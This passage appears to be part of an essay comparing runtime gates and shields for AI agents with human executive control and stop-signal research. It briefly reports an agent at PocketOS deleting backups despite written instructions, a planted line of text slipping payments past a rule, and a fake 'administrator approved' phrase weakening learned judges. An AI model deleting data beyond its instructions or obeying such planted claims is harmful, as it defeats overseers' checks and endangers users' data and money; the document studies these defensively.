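Ligatti and colleagues proved that the more elaborate monitors enforce no more policies than the simpler ones if two conditions hold. The program must be free to attempt its actions in any order, and the monitor must let each acceptable action through before considering the next. All four kinds can then enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce a policy that allows a later action to repair a violation, because a monitor that steps in at the violation may interfere with a program that was about to comply, and if it waits, the program may never comply.

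The extra powers do help when the monitor can delay actions without changing what they mean. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, market customers must pay for the apples they take. An edit automaton can hold back "take" until the customer pays, then release both actions together. Delaying actions is harder with an AI agent, which usually waits for the result of one tool call before it chooses the next.

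Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone, so a gate must allow or refuse each action before it takes effect. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy, without blocking any compliant sequence of actions, only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the agent has broken it. The policy "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation" does not meet these conditions. An edit automaton could hold a payment until the confirmation came, but a gate must allow or refuse the payment immediately.

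Ray also found a limit on Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the checker. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, no general procedure can determine whether a given set of rules will ever forbid anything, even if a person wrote those rules by hand. The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up and each rule compares one of them with a fixed limit. Such rules are enough for spending caps and quotas.

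### Shields that plan ahead

Sometimes the last step before a violation is too late to intervene. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its "shield" blocks any action that could lead to a situation with no guaranteed safe way out.

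They illustrate it with a water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for three seconds each time it opens or closes. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the learning program tries to open the valve. The level can reach at most 97 in the next second, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and by then the level could reach 101. Checking only one second ahead would miss this. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93, because three seconds of filling at up to 2 litres per second can raise the level from 93 to 99. At the bottom of the tank, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, which leaves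 at least 1 litre after three seconds with the valve closed.

To build a shield, engineers need a precise definition of safety and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. A computer then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every situation from which the system can stay safe, even if the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these situations. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

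Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the combined system never breaks the safety rule and that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Neither proof depends on how the learning program works inside, which is an advantage when the program is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Both results depend on the model of the environment. If the real environment does something the model ruled out, the construction counts the game as won from then on, and the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a shield enforcing the rule "always keep one copy" could have approved the deletion that destroyed PocketOS's backups if its model placed them on a separate volume.

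A "preemptive" shield removes unsafe options before the agent chooses, while a "post-posed" shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In the storage example, a preemptive shield might remove the delete function for any folder that has no second copy. A post-posed shield might let the agent request the deletion but then move the folder to a recycle bin.

The post-posed arrangement works with a program that has already finished learning and has no information about the shield. If the program is still learning, engineers must decide how to train it when the shield overrules it. They can penalize the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement action earned. If they reward it, the program may keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely, because it is never penalized for doing so. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the program will stop either, so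 the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

A gate's effect on performance also depends on when engineers add it. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), a program that trains with a shield learns a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits. If engineers add the shield only after training, the program may already have learned a strategy that conflicts with it, and the corrections can hurt performance more than if the program had trained with the shield. A gate around an existing language-model agent is usually added after training.

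Premise 3 of the analogy argument is that the human executive works by vetoing outputs. Only the post-posed shield works like that. A preemptive shield removes bad options before the agent chooses, so there is no bad choice to veto. Since it gives the same safety guarantee, an engineer doesn't need premise 3 to be true of people.

### Facts and purposes that the call does not show

All these results take the policy as given. In Anderson's design, an authority outside the system decides what each user may do, and the monitor only applies the decision. Someone still has to turn an informal requirement into exact definitions. Schneider warned that this can require a detailed understanding of the program, because there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and the definition of "send" has to include them all.

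Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) had a similar, minor problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They searched recordings of agents for tool calls that represented an approval, and one of their search terms, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

"Inappropriate" is much harder to define than "send". A call that deletes a folder might contain only the folder's name, so the call can be identical whether or not the deletion is appropriate. Deleting the folder is a mistake if it holds the only backup of the customer records, but good housekeeping if three other copies exist. If the customers have left and asked the company to erase their data, deleting even the last copy may be a duty, though the deletion may be illegal if one of those customers is suing the company.

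Ligatti and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory, since a monitor may be unable to enforce a policy that depends on facts hidden from it. One remedy is to give the monitor more facts. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* consists of small pieces of Python code that examine both the details of a call and the current state of the database. The storage rule that requires a second verified copy would work the same way.

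A gate can also use the history of a task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules that depend on which approvals led up to an action and where the instructions for it came from. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a general rule of this type, that an irreversible action requires an earlier approval:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

□ means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every a", and ◆ means "at some time in the past". In the general version, a stands for the whole task, so permission to delete one temporary file would also cover the backup. A stricter version ties each approval to a particular folder. Both versions need a record of approvals, but the recordings Kekatos and colleagues used rarely had one. In practice, the general rules therefore reacted only to risky types of action and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

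The record that the gate checks must also be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a payment if the payee's details had appeared earlier in the task. An attacker who could plant one line of text got past the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by requiring the details to come from the specific lookup meant to supply them.

So a gate can consider much that the call itself doesn't show, including copies, approvals and sources. Kekatos and colleagues put rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class, which their method does not cover. A lawyer's email saying "please hang on to everything from the Henderson years" makes the deletion inappropriate without naming the folder or using the word "delete".

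### The rule-writer's problem

Simple rules about size, age and number of copies are easy to check, but they do not capture what the lawyer meant. A component would have to judge meaning to determine whether the email applies to the folder, and only learned programs do this at all well for open-ended material like this. A gate that relies on a learned component is no longer fixed in the sense that premise 5 requires. Its designer also has the same reason to distrust the component as to distrust the agent, since both learned their behaviour from data.

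Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. One policy caps the total it may transfer to each recipient per day, and another forbids it to send anything after the user withdraws permission. A fixed gate can enforce both exactly. A third policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a message "contains personal information" requires a judge that sometimes gets it wrong.

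Such a judge will miss some violations and block some messages that were fine. Making it stricter reduces the misses but increases the false blocks. Ray shows that, for any fixed set of information about a call, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. A judge that could open the folder might therefore do much better than one that receives only the folder's size and age.

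One of Ray's tests shows how much context can matter when judging an action. He gave language models two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with the same action and the same instruction behind it. In the authorised version the instruction came from the user, and in the unauthorised version it came from text that a tool had returned, where an attacker might have planted it. A judge that looked only at the action would do no better than chance. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, and one with 3 billion did so in about 56%.

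This supports learned judges less than it first appears to, because software can record the source of an instruction, and a fixed rule with access to an accurate record would get every pair right. Added text can also make learned judges less accurate. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already given approval, 8 of 11 judges missed more violations. The case for a learned judge is strongest where no record could settle the matter, as with the lawyer's email, but that is also where it is hardest to know how often the judge is wrong.

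If the designer keeps to simple rules, whoever writes them has to judge what is inappropriate. Psychologists complain that the homunculus hides unexplained work inside the head. With a gate, a person does that work, and has to think of the backup folder before the agent comes across it. People do write sensible rules, but the gate only stores decisions that somebody made earlier. It therefore does not reproduce the part of human self-control that recognises a new situation as a bad one to act in.

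### What simple rules can still do

The best reply is that a gate can be worth having even if it doesn't recognise everything inappropriate. An agent might try to delete the backup by mistake, because an attacker's text misled it, or because of a quirk of its training. If a small checker screens every deletion and blocks any that would remove the last verified copy of something, the backup survives in all three cases, and the designer need not know which one occurred. This argument needs only a tolerable number of false blocks and the narrow version of premise 5, about actions that somebody has named in advance, so it holds whether or not people have a central executive.

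Many serious harms fall into classes that people can name, such as losing the last copy of something, paying out too much money, or continuing after permission has ended. To enforce Ray's daily cap, the gate needs only a running total for each recipient. With a cap of £1,000, it allows transfers of £400 and £500 but blocks a further £200, because the total would be £1,100. It doesn't need to determine whether the third payment was fraud.

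Rules can also be stricter than the policy people care about. Nobody can write down exactly which old folders matter, but a company could require approval to delete any folder above a certain size. This protects the backup even if nobody has identified it. It also delays the deletion of some enormous folders of rubbish, so whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delays do compared with the harm it prevents. Keeping rubbish for an extra day uses a little storage, whereas losing the customer records might put the company out of business. A strict rule is harder to justify for an agent that answers urgent requests all day, because each delay may do as much harm as it prevents.

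Designers can sometimes avoid the question of meaning by changing what an action does. If "delete" moves a folder to a recycle bin for thirty days, a wrong deletion can be undone during that time, and the gate only has to block attempts to empty the bin early. In Ray's analysis, replacing actions with safer ones does not let a gate enforce any new kind of policy, but it can preserve more useful work than refusing them.

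Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks work purely through meaning and break no rule about where data may go, and that no formal guardrail can stop these without also blocking useful work. Designers can send uncertain cases to a person. *Trident* (2026) describes a system with a basic policy that always applies and another policy for the particular task. If a call passes the basic policy but the task policy does not cover it, the user decides. The designers chose not to have the language model that wrote the task policy add a new rule, because the agent could then influence its own limits by what it asked for.

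A person can weigh purposes that no rule mentions, but people have limited attention. Kekatos and colleagues thought their general rules were better suited to flagging runs for human review than to blocking actions automatically, but even then someone would have to review more than a quarter of the harmless runs. A reviewer who sees that many requests may start approving them out of habit. Ray treats a human reviewer as part of the guarantee only if the reviewer's answers always respect the policy, which is hard to sustain over dozens of requests.

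The wording of the approval request can help the reviewer catch a mistake. "Delete this folder, last opened fourteen months ago?" gives the reviewer the same facts that misled the agent, and most people would probably say yes. Adding "no other copy found" would make many of them stop and check, and the gate can search for other copies using a fixed rule.

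## Changing which action wins, compared with blocking the winner

The supervisor in the theory that Baddeley borrowed from Norman and Shallice makes some actions more likely and others less likely while they are still competing, and the competition decides which one the person performs. The supervisor doesn't veto actions, though premise 3 requires it to.

### How an action wins

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, describe three states of a schema. A dormant schema sits in long-term memory and has no effect on behaviour. An activated schema is ready for use and has an activation value, a number for how strongly the person is disposed towards it. A selected schema controls what the person does. For an employee tidying the company's storage, the process would run roughly like this:

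1. Starting the clean-up activates the schemas for its parts, such as sorting folders, opening them and deleting them.
2. Cues add activation. Each schema has trigger conditions, and a closer match adds more. An enormous folder that nobody has opened for fourteen months matches the conditions for deleting very well.
3. Competing schemas inhibit one another, which widens any lead that one of them already has.
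4. When a schema's activation passes a threshold, it takes control. It then keeps running until it reaches its goal, something switches it off, or it lacks something it needs.

Norman and Shallice call this automatic competition "contention scheduling". It can handle familiar work without supervision. The supervisory attentional system monitors ongoing activity and can raise or lower the activation of particular schemas. Its control is "directed only at activation value, not directly at the selection", and when attention moves elsewhere, the activation returns to its normal level.

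People need the supervisor to plan, to handle unexpected errors, to do tasks that are new, poorly learned, dangerous or difficult, and to resist a habit or temptation. Its judgements are generally better than those of contention scheduling alone, but it is slow and has to take actions one at a time. People often perform a well-practised skill less smoothly when they pay close attention to it.

The supervisor can lower a schema's activation so far that the person does not act even when the cues match perfectly. This has much the same effect as a veto, but only if the supervisor supplies enough inhibition. Norman and Shallice predict that a strong enough cue will win even against something the person is deliberately attending to. They cite the Stroop effect, in which people trying to name the colour of a word's ink are distracted by the word itself.

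Norman and Shallice also cite an experiment by McLean and Shulman, who directed people's attention towards a possible signal and then distracted them. Some of the earlier preference for that signal remained. Norman and Shallice thought this fitted a biasing process better than one in which attention does the selecting. The experiment concerned attention to signals, so it is fairly indirect evidence about actions.

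### The activation rule

Norman and Shallice gave their theory only in words. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned the part about routine behaviour into a computer model, which made instant coffee from a simulated breakfast tray holding 13 objects. On each processing cycle, the model updates every schema's activation by this rule:

A(t+1) = σ(P × σ⁻¹(A(t)) + IN(t))

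- A(t) is the schema's activation on cycle t, between 0 and 1, and A(t+1) is its activation on the next cycle.
- IN(t) is the net input the schema receives on cycle t. It can be positive or negative.
- P is persistence, the share of earlier input that carries over to the next cycle. Cooper and Shallice set it to 0.80.
- σ is an S-shaped function that keeps activation between 0 and 1. An input of zero gives the resting activation, which they set to 0.10.
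- σ⁻¹ is the same function in reverse. It converts the current activation back to the scale on which the model adds up inputs.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + 9e⁻²ˣ) fits this description. With this function, a schema that gets no input falls from 0.70 to 0.56 after one cycle and to 0.44 after two. Keeping it at 0.70 takes a steady net input of about 0.30, so a boost from the supervisor wears off unless the supervisor keeps supplying it.

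The net input is a weighted sum of four influences, plus a little random noise:

- The environment adds activation when the objects a schema needs are present and active in the model's representation of the scene.
- Competing schemas subtract activation in proportion to how far they are above their own resting level.
- A schema adds to its own activation until it has achieved all its subgoals, and then subtracts from it so that another schema can take over.
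- Top-down influence comes from a larger task or from the supervisor. A selected task with an activation of 0.8 and four subgoals, for example, gives 0.2 to each schema that could achieve a subgoal that is ready to start.

A schema takes control when its activation passes 0.60. Cooper and Shallice assume that the supervisor can affect behaviour only by exciting or inhibiting schemas, but their model does not contain a working supervisor. If the supervisor triggers a schema's goal, the schema gets a top-down influence of 1, and the model does not explain why the supervisor picked that goal. The homunculus problem therefore remains, although the unexplained supervisor now does much less.

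### Deleting or asking first

Suppose two of the employee's schemas compete, "delete" and "ask first". Without help from the supervisor, they would reach activations of 0.7 and 0.5. For simplicity, this example ignores noise and mutual inhibition and assumes that the schema with the higher activation wins.

| What intervenes | "Delete" | "Ask first" | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.5 | The employee deletes the folder |
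| The supervisor adds 0.3 to "ask first" | 0.7 | 0.8 | The employee asks |
| The supervisor adds 0.1 to "ask first" | 0.7 | 0.6 | The employee deletes the folder, which is a slip |
| A gate blocks deletion | 0.7 | 0.5 | "Delete" wins, the gate stops it, and nothing happens in its place |

In the third row, the supervisor supports the right action too weakly, so the employee still deletes the backup. The gate would block the deletion just as reliably if the activation of "delete" were 0.99.

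The gate also leaves both numbers unchanged. The agent still prefers deletion, so it might try the same call again, look for another way to delete the folder, or give up on the task. If the gate reports its refusal, as *Sapien*'s enforcer does, the report is a new cue that may prompt the agent to ask someone, but the agent still has to work out what to do instead.

The supervisor could also subtract 0.3 from "delete", leaving it at 0.4 against 0.5 for "ask first". Both schemas would be below Cooper and Shallice's threshold of 0.60, so neither would take control at first, and the result would briefly look like the gate's. But "delete" would now be 0.3 above its resting level instead of 0.6, so it would inhibit "ask first" half as much. "Ask first" could then rise past the threshold. Blocking a tool call doesn't reduce the inhibition of alternative actions in this way.

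### Everyday slips

According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, the slips that interested Norman ranged from setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and arriving at the office to errors that could cause an air crash. The psychologist James Reason asked 35 people to keep diaries of actions that did not go as planned, and they recorded an average of just under one a day. One person went to the garage to drive to work but stopped to put on gardening boots and jacket. William James had described a man who went to his bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed.

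These are capture errors, in which a familiar routine takes over from the one the person intended. The theory explains them well. Both routines begin in the same place with similar cues, and the more frequent one tends to win if the supervisor is occupied. Cooper and Shallice note that Reason's participants typically rated their distraction during a slip as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

However, the same slips would occur if the executive checked each action and either allowed or stopped it. A person thinking about something else might still put on the boots because the executive failed to stop the action. Capture errors are good evidence that habits can run without supervision, but they can't show how the supervisor corrects a habit when the person is paying attention.

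Norman and Shallice describe a slip in which one of them had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but after a brief lapse of attention "the cake got eaten". The inhibition lasted only as long as the attention did, whereas a gate's rule does not lapse in this way.

Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues questioned whether slips should be blamed on the supervisor at all, since they usually happen during routine tasks, which the theory says people can perform without it. They suggested that the fault might lie in top-down control within the routine system. Cooper and Shallice's model doesn't settle this, because it gives top-down influence from a larger task the same weight as influence from the supervisor. A slip may therefore show that an intention was too weak without showing that a separate executive failed.

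### Patients who use whatever is in reach

Similar errors become more frequent after frontal lobe damage, as *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity* notes. A striking example is utilisation behaviour, which the neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983. He placed everyday objects, such as a glass, within patients' reach, and some patients picked them up and used them without being asked. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) report in *Utilization Behavior* that these patients notice no conflict between what they do and what they intend, and when asked, say they wanted to do it.

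A patient might reasonably think that a doctor who holds out a glass wants them to use it. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, therefore also tested a patient with damage to both frontal lobes by giving him other tasks without drawing his attention to nearby objects. He still picked them up and used them. He did so most often in the brief gaps between tasks, and more often during listening and speaking tasks than during looking and moving tasks.

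Both patterns fit contention scheduling. In a gap between tasks, no other schema is strongly active, so one triggered by a nearby object can win. A spoken task leaves the hands free, whereas a manual task activates schemas that compete for them. On this account, the patient's weakened supervisor no longer keeps the intended schema more active than those triggered by the surroundings.

Norman and Shallice explain two seemingly opposite symptoms by the same weakness in the supervisor. Some frontal patients keep sorting cards by a rule after being told it is wrong, while others are easily distracted. If one schema is much more active than the rest, a weak supervisor can't override it. If several are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings keep changing which one wins. Boosting the intended task's schema would help in both cases. A supervisor that could only veto would have to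 stop each distraction separately, and would still need something else to restart the task.

Cooper and Shallice tested whether weak top-down influence could produce this kind of behaviour. They varied the weight of top-down influence relative to environmental influence in their model from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and ran the model 50 times at each setting. It made coffee without errors when the weight was between about 0.75 and 0.95. Below 0.35, it mostly picked up and put down the same object repeatedly, which they compare to utilisation behaviour in a patient.

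This shows that a weak bias can produce something like the symptom. It does not rule out a damaged veto, because Cooper and Shallice's model did not include one. The model also matched other patients only partly. One man whose everyday actions became disorganised after frontal damage often used the wrong object, and put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times. The model hardly ever produced such errors when Cooper and Shallice varied this weight alone.

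Other explanations are more compatible with a mechanism that blocks actions. Lhermitte thought the frontal lobes normally inhibit parietal areas that respond to objects, and that damage releases those responses. Iaccarino and colleagues also describe work by Balani and others on a patient, F.K., which suggested that he had two separate problems. One was trouble giving priority to the goals of the current task, which sounds like weak biasing. The other was trouble inhibiting a response once inappropriate information had become active, which is closer to a failed veto.

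*Utilization behavior* (Besnard, Allain and colleagues, 2010) compared ways of provoking utilisation behaviour in 35 patients with brain damage and 35 other people. In its new procedure, people describe an everyday activity while objects suddenly appear in front of them. The same group later tried this procedure on 30 patients with frontal damage, and 12 showed utilisation behaviour. Lhermitte's procedure produced the behaviour in 3 of the 30, and giving patients unrelated tasks produced it in none.

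The researchers think their procedure works through "double activation", from the words and from the objects. This fits the idea that activation from different sources adds up, so two cues that are too weak separately could together push a schema past its threshold. But some of their patients performed normally on standard tests of inhibition, including the Stroop test. This is a problem for any theory in which one general supervisor does all the inhibiting, whether by bias or by veto.

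### Minsky's suppressors and censors

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), his theory of the mind as a collection of simple agents, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky drew a related distinction between agents he called suppressors and censors. A suppressor waits until a bad idea has arisen, then prevents the person from acting on it until an alternative comes to mind. A censor acts earlier, responding to the states of mind that usually lead to the bad idea and diverting the person before it occurs.

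An employee who thinks of deleting the folder and then stops is using a suppressor. An employee with a censor might turn to another folder on seeing the word "archive", without considering deletion. A censor saves the time spent developing and abandoning a bad plan, but it is harder to get right, because many states of mind can lead to the same bad idea and some of them also lead to good ones. A censor that steers the employee away from every archive would save the backup but also leave many files that should be deleted.

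In Minsky's terms, a gate is a suppressor, because it needs a proposed tool call to act on. Norman and Shallice's supervisor is harder to classify. It acts before an action wins, as a censor would, but the person may already be aware of the activated schema as an idea. It can also strengthen "ask first", whereas censors and suppressors only hold things back. Biasing and vetoing differ in when control happens, which Minsky's distinction covers, but also in whether control works by degrees and whether it can promote a better action.

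### Biases and vetoes in software

Written instructions, such as "ask before you delete anything", are the most familiar way to bias an agent. The instructions at PocketOS failed, much like the supervisor's weak boost in the third row of the table. Nobody has measured how far they changed the agent's preferences, so we can't take the comparison much further.

A more literal version changes the scores that a language model gives to each possible next piece of text. Some programming interfaces let developers raise or lower particular scores. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two labels, "delete" and "ask", each a single piece of text, with a 70% chance of "delete". Adding 2 to the score for "ask" multiplies the odds of asking by e², or about 7.4, which lowers the chance of deletion to about 24%. Over hundreds of such decisions, the agent would still delete many folders it should have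 asked about.

Removing an option before the agent chooses, as a preemptive shield does, acts before the choice like a bias and is absolute like a veto. If "delete" is unavailable, "ask first" no longer has to compete with it. There is a human parallel in *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks*, which describes a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe. He added no unnecessary steps to a routine task when only the objects he needed were present, but added a few when related objects were there too. Leaving out the related objects helped him without repairing his supervisory system. Similarly, an agent with no delete function is safer but no better at deciding what to delete.

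Gates block actions, and so do learned guards that refuse a tool call after the agent has written it. A guard might use far more judgement than a gate, but if it can only allow or refuse a call, it acts at the same point and leaves the agent to choose a replacement. A person who approves or rejects each deletion also leaves that choice to the agent, unless they tell it what to do instead. A post-posed shield that swaps a deletion for a move to the recycle bin supplies a replacement. It still differs from Norman and Shallice's supervisor because it imposes the new action directly rather than leaving the outcome to a competition between actions.

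Many systems could sensibly use both methods. Instructions can make the agent likely to ask before deleting a doubtful folder, and a gate can block the deletion if the agent tries it anyway. The better the instructions work, the less often the gate has to interrupt and the less often the agent gets stuck.

### Whether premise 3 survives

Premise 3 wrongly describes the mechanism Baddeley adopted. In Norman and Shallice's theory, people avoid an inappropriate action mainly because the supervisor has helped a different action to win. Anyone who cites Baddeley as evidence that a gate will work is therefore citing a theory of a different kind of control. The obvious way to copy that theory is to put a supervisor inside the process that chooses the agent's actions. *Contention Scheduling*, by Andronache and Scheutz, examined whether robots could select their actions using the half of this design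 that handles routine actions.

The evidence that top-down control biases actions rather than vetoing them is weaker than the theory's clear wording suggests. Slips and utilisation behaviour show that cues can drive action when top-down control is weak, but a failing veto could explain many of the same cases. People may have a separate ability to cancel an action after it has begun, which would be a better model for a gate than anything in contention scheduling.

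In practice, the mismatch matters most when doing nothing is harmful. Suppose the disk is nearly full and customers' orders will fail when it runs out of space. Blocking the deletion still protects the backup, but someone or something then has to choose another way to free up space before orders fail.

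## Stopping an action that has already begun

Suppose the employee is already reaching for the delete key when they notice the word "customers" in the folder's name. They may still stop in time. Psychologists call this response inhibition. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, note that psychologists dispute how much inhibition explains in many tests of self-control, but mostly agree that people use some form of it when they deliberately stop a movement they have prepared. Response inhibition is the human ability closest to a veto, and the best remaining support for premise 3.

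### The race between going and stopping

In the stop-signal task, a person presses a left or right key as fast as possible to match an arrow. On a minority of trials a stop signal, such as a tone, follows the arrow after a short delay, and the person tries not to press. People usually succeed if the tone comes soon after the arrow and fail if it comes just before they would have pressed.

In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan modeled stopping as a race between two processes. The arrow starts a "go" process and the tone starts a "stop" process. If the stop process finishes first, the person doesn't press. Researchers can't observe when a successful stop finishes, because there is no press to time, but they can use the model to estimate how long stopping takes. This estimate is called the stop-signal reaction time.

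In the simplest version, the stop-signal reaction time is the same on every trial. A person fails to stop whenever the go process takes less time than the stop delay plus the stop-signal reaction time, so the chance of failure is:

P(fail) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = d + s

- f(t) is the distribution of go times, measured from the arrow.
- d is the stop delay, the time between the arrow and the tone.
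- s is the stop-signal reaction time.

Suppose a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and stopping takes 220 milliseconds. (Real go times usually have a longer tail of slow responses.) If the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes 420 milliseconds after the arrow. That is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean go time, and about 21% of go times are shorter.

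| Stop delay | Stop process finishes at | Chance of failing to stop | Average response time when stopping fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 420 ms | 21% | 363 ms |
| 280 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 420 ms |
| 350 ms | 570 ms | 76% | 459 ms |

The last column follows from the same assumption. When the stop signal comes early, only the fastest go processes finish before they can be stopped, so the responses that aren't stopped at short delays should be especially fast.

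Researchers run the calculation in reverse to find the stopping time. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who fails to stop on 45% of stop trials and completes 200 ordinary trials. The stop process must finish at about the time of the 90th fastest ordinary response. If that response took 487 milliseconds and the stop signal came after an average delay of 267 milliseconds, the stopping time is 220 milliseconds. Most experiments lengthen the delay after each success and shorten it after each failure, often by 50 milliseconds, which keeps the failure rate near 50%.

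All of this requires the two processes to be independent in two senses. On any one trial, the time the go process takes must be unrelated to the time the stop process takes. The distribution of go times must also be the same whether or not a stop signal appears. Without the second assumption, researchers could not use trials without a stop signal to estimate go times on trials where the person stopped.

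### How fast people stop, and stops that never start

Healthy adults typically take 200 to 250 milliseconds to stop an action after a signal. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020) found averages between 204 and 219 milliseconds in five experiments. In two of these, with 42 people in all, they also recorded electrical activity in the muscles of the responding fingers. On about half of the trials where people stopped, the muscles had already been active, but not strongly enough to press the key. This activity began to fall about 147 milliseconds after the stop signal, about 60 milliseconds before the stopping time calculated from key presses. Jana and colleagues think the difference reflects a brief final stage of movement that people cannot interrupt.

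People can cancel an action after their muscles have started on it. This is better evidence for a veto than the slips and brain injuries that Norman and Shallice drew on, because the action had clearly begun before it was stopped. Cancelling an action this way also differs from what a gate does, since a blocked tool call never starts to run.

Sometimes the stop process does not start at all, which psychologists call a trigger failure. They can detect it by presenting the stop signal at the same moment as the arrow. If the stop process starts, it should easily finish in time to prevent the response, yet some people still respond. Jana and colleagues estimated that trigger failures occurred on 4% of stop trials. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* puts the figure at about 1% in its own version of the task, and at 4–18% in standard button-pressing versions. Rates vary far more between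 individuals. In *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, every participant had some trigger failures, at rates from 2.5% to 45%.

A trigger failure rate of 4% would raise the 21% in the worked example to about 24%, because the person fails on all of the trigger-failure trials and on 21% of the rest. However early the stop signal comes, this person will fail to stop on at least 4% of trials, and the person with a trigger failure rate of 45% will fail on nearly half.

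The stopping time also includes the time a person takes to detect the signal and select stopping as the response, as Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) point out in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*. They think psychologists too often attribute a slow stop to weak "inhibition" when the person may have been slow to notice the tone. The task makes noticing as easy as possible, since participants know in advance what the signal is and what to do about it, whereas an employee about to delete the only copy of something gets no such signal.

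### Stopping with a full memory

If response inhibition is a function of Baddeley's central executive, loading working memory should make stopping harder. *Working Memory Load Selectively Influences Response Inhibition in a Stop Signal Task* (2021) tested this by having people do the stop-signal task while holding either a small or a large amount in memory. They took longer to stop under the larger load, but their go responses were no slower. This fits the theory fairly well, but differences in people's working memory capacity did not account for the effect. One might expect them to if stopping and remembering simply used the same limited resource.

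Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *A dual-task approach to inform the taxonomy of inhibition-related processes*, combined stopping with several other tasks. People were consistently slower to stop when they also did either of two memory tasks, the N-back task (the general form of Cooper's 2-back task) or directed forgetting, in which they have to forget some of what they have just seen. Tasks that required attention or switching had mixed effects. For example, stopping was slower when a cue showed people which task to do next, but not when the tasks alternated predictably.

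The slowing was about the same whether the other task on a trial was easy or hard. Most of it therefore seems to come from keeping a second set of instructions ready, and less from momentary competition for attention.

An earlier experiment found no such impairment. In *Stopping while going! Response inhibition does not suffer dual-task interference*, Yamaguchi, Logan and Bissett gave people two response tasks at once and had them stop one of the responses, and stopping took no longer than usual. The two results may be compatible, because making a second response is different from holding information in memory. But the earlier result makes it hard to defend the claim that anything that occupies the executive also impairs stopping.

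Even a modest slowdown in stopping can matter when the race is close. If a memory load lengthened the stopping time in the worked example from 220 to 250 milliseconds, the failure rate at a delay of 280 milliseconds would rise from 50% to 62%. A fixed gate on a busy server may also slow down, but the tool call doesn't run until the gate has finished.

### The point of no return

In the stop-signal task, an arrow prompts the action, whereas an employee tidying folders usually decides when to press delete. Before a voluntary movement, a slow electrical signal called the readiness potential builds up over the motor areas of the brain, sometimes for more than a second. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, this signal began several hundred milliseconds before the moment when people reported deciding to move. The finding started a long argument about free will and left open whether people can still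 cancel a movement once the signal is building.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a 2016 experiment in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can stop an action that has already begun. Ten people played a game against a computer. Players could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed it while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then used the players' recorded brain activity to train a program to predict movements. In the later stages, the program turned the light red when it detected that a player was preparing to move.

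At first, players pressed the button while the light was green in about two-thirds of trials. Once the computer could predict them, this fell to about one-third. In roughly 20% of these later trials, they pressed after the light had turned red. In about 15%, their calf muscle became active but they stopped before pressing. In the rest, the light turned red and they did not visibly move.

Those last trials are ambiguous, since the player might have cancelled a movement or might never have been about to make one. Two results help distinguish these cases. On 40% of trials in the later stages, the program recorded its prediction without changing the light, and many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the player moved. When the light did turn red, players hardly ever moved more than 200 milliseconds later, which suggests that they had cancelled. A second brain signal associated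 with preparing to move also appeared in the ambiguous trials, but not when the light had turned red at random.

The researchers concluded that people can cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it begins. After that, they cannot avoid starting to move, although they can sometimes stop before they finish. The cutoff probably varies between movements. *Probing for Intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds.

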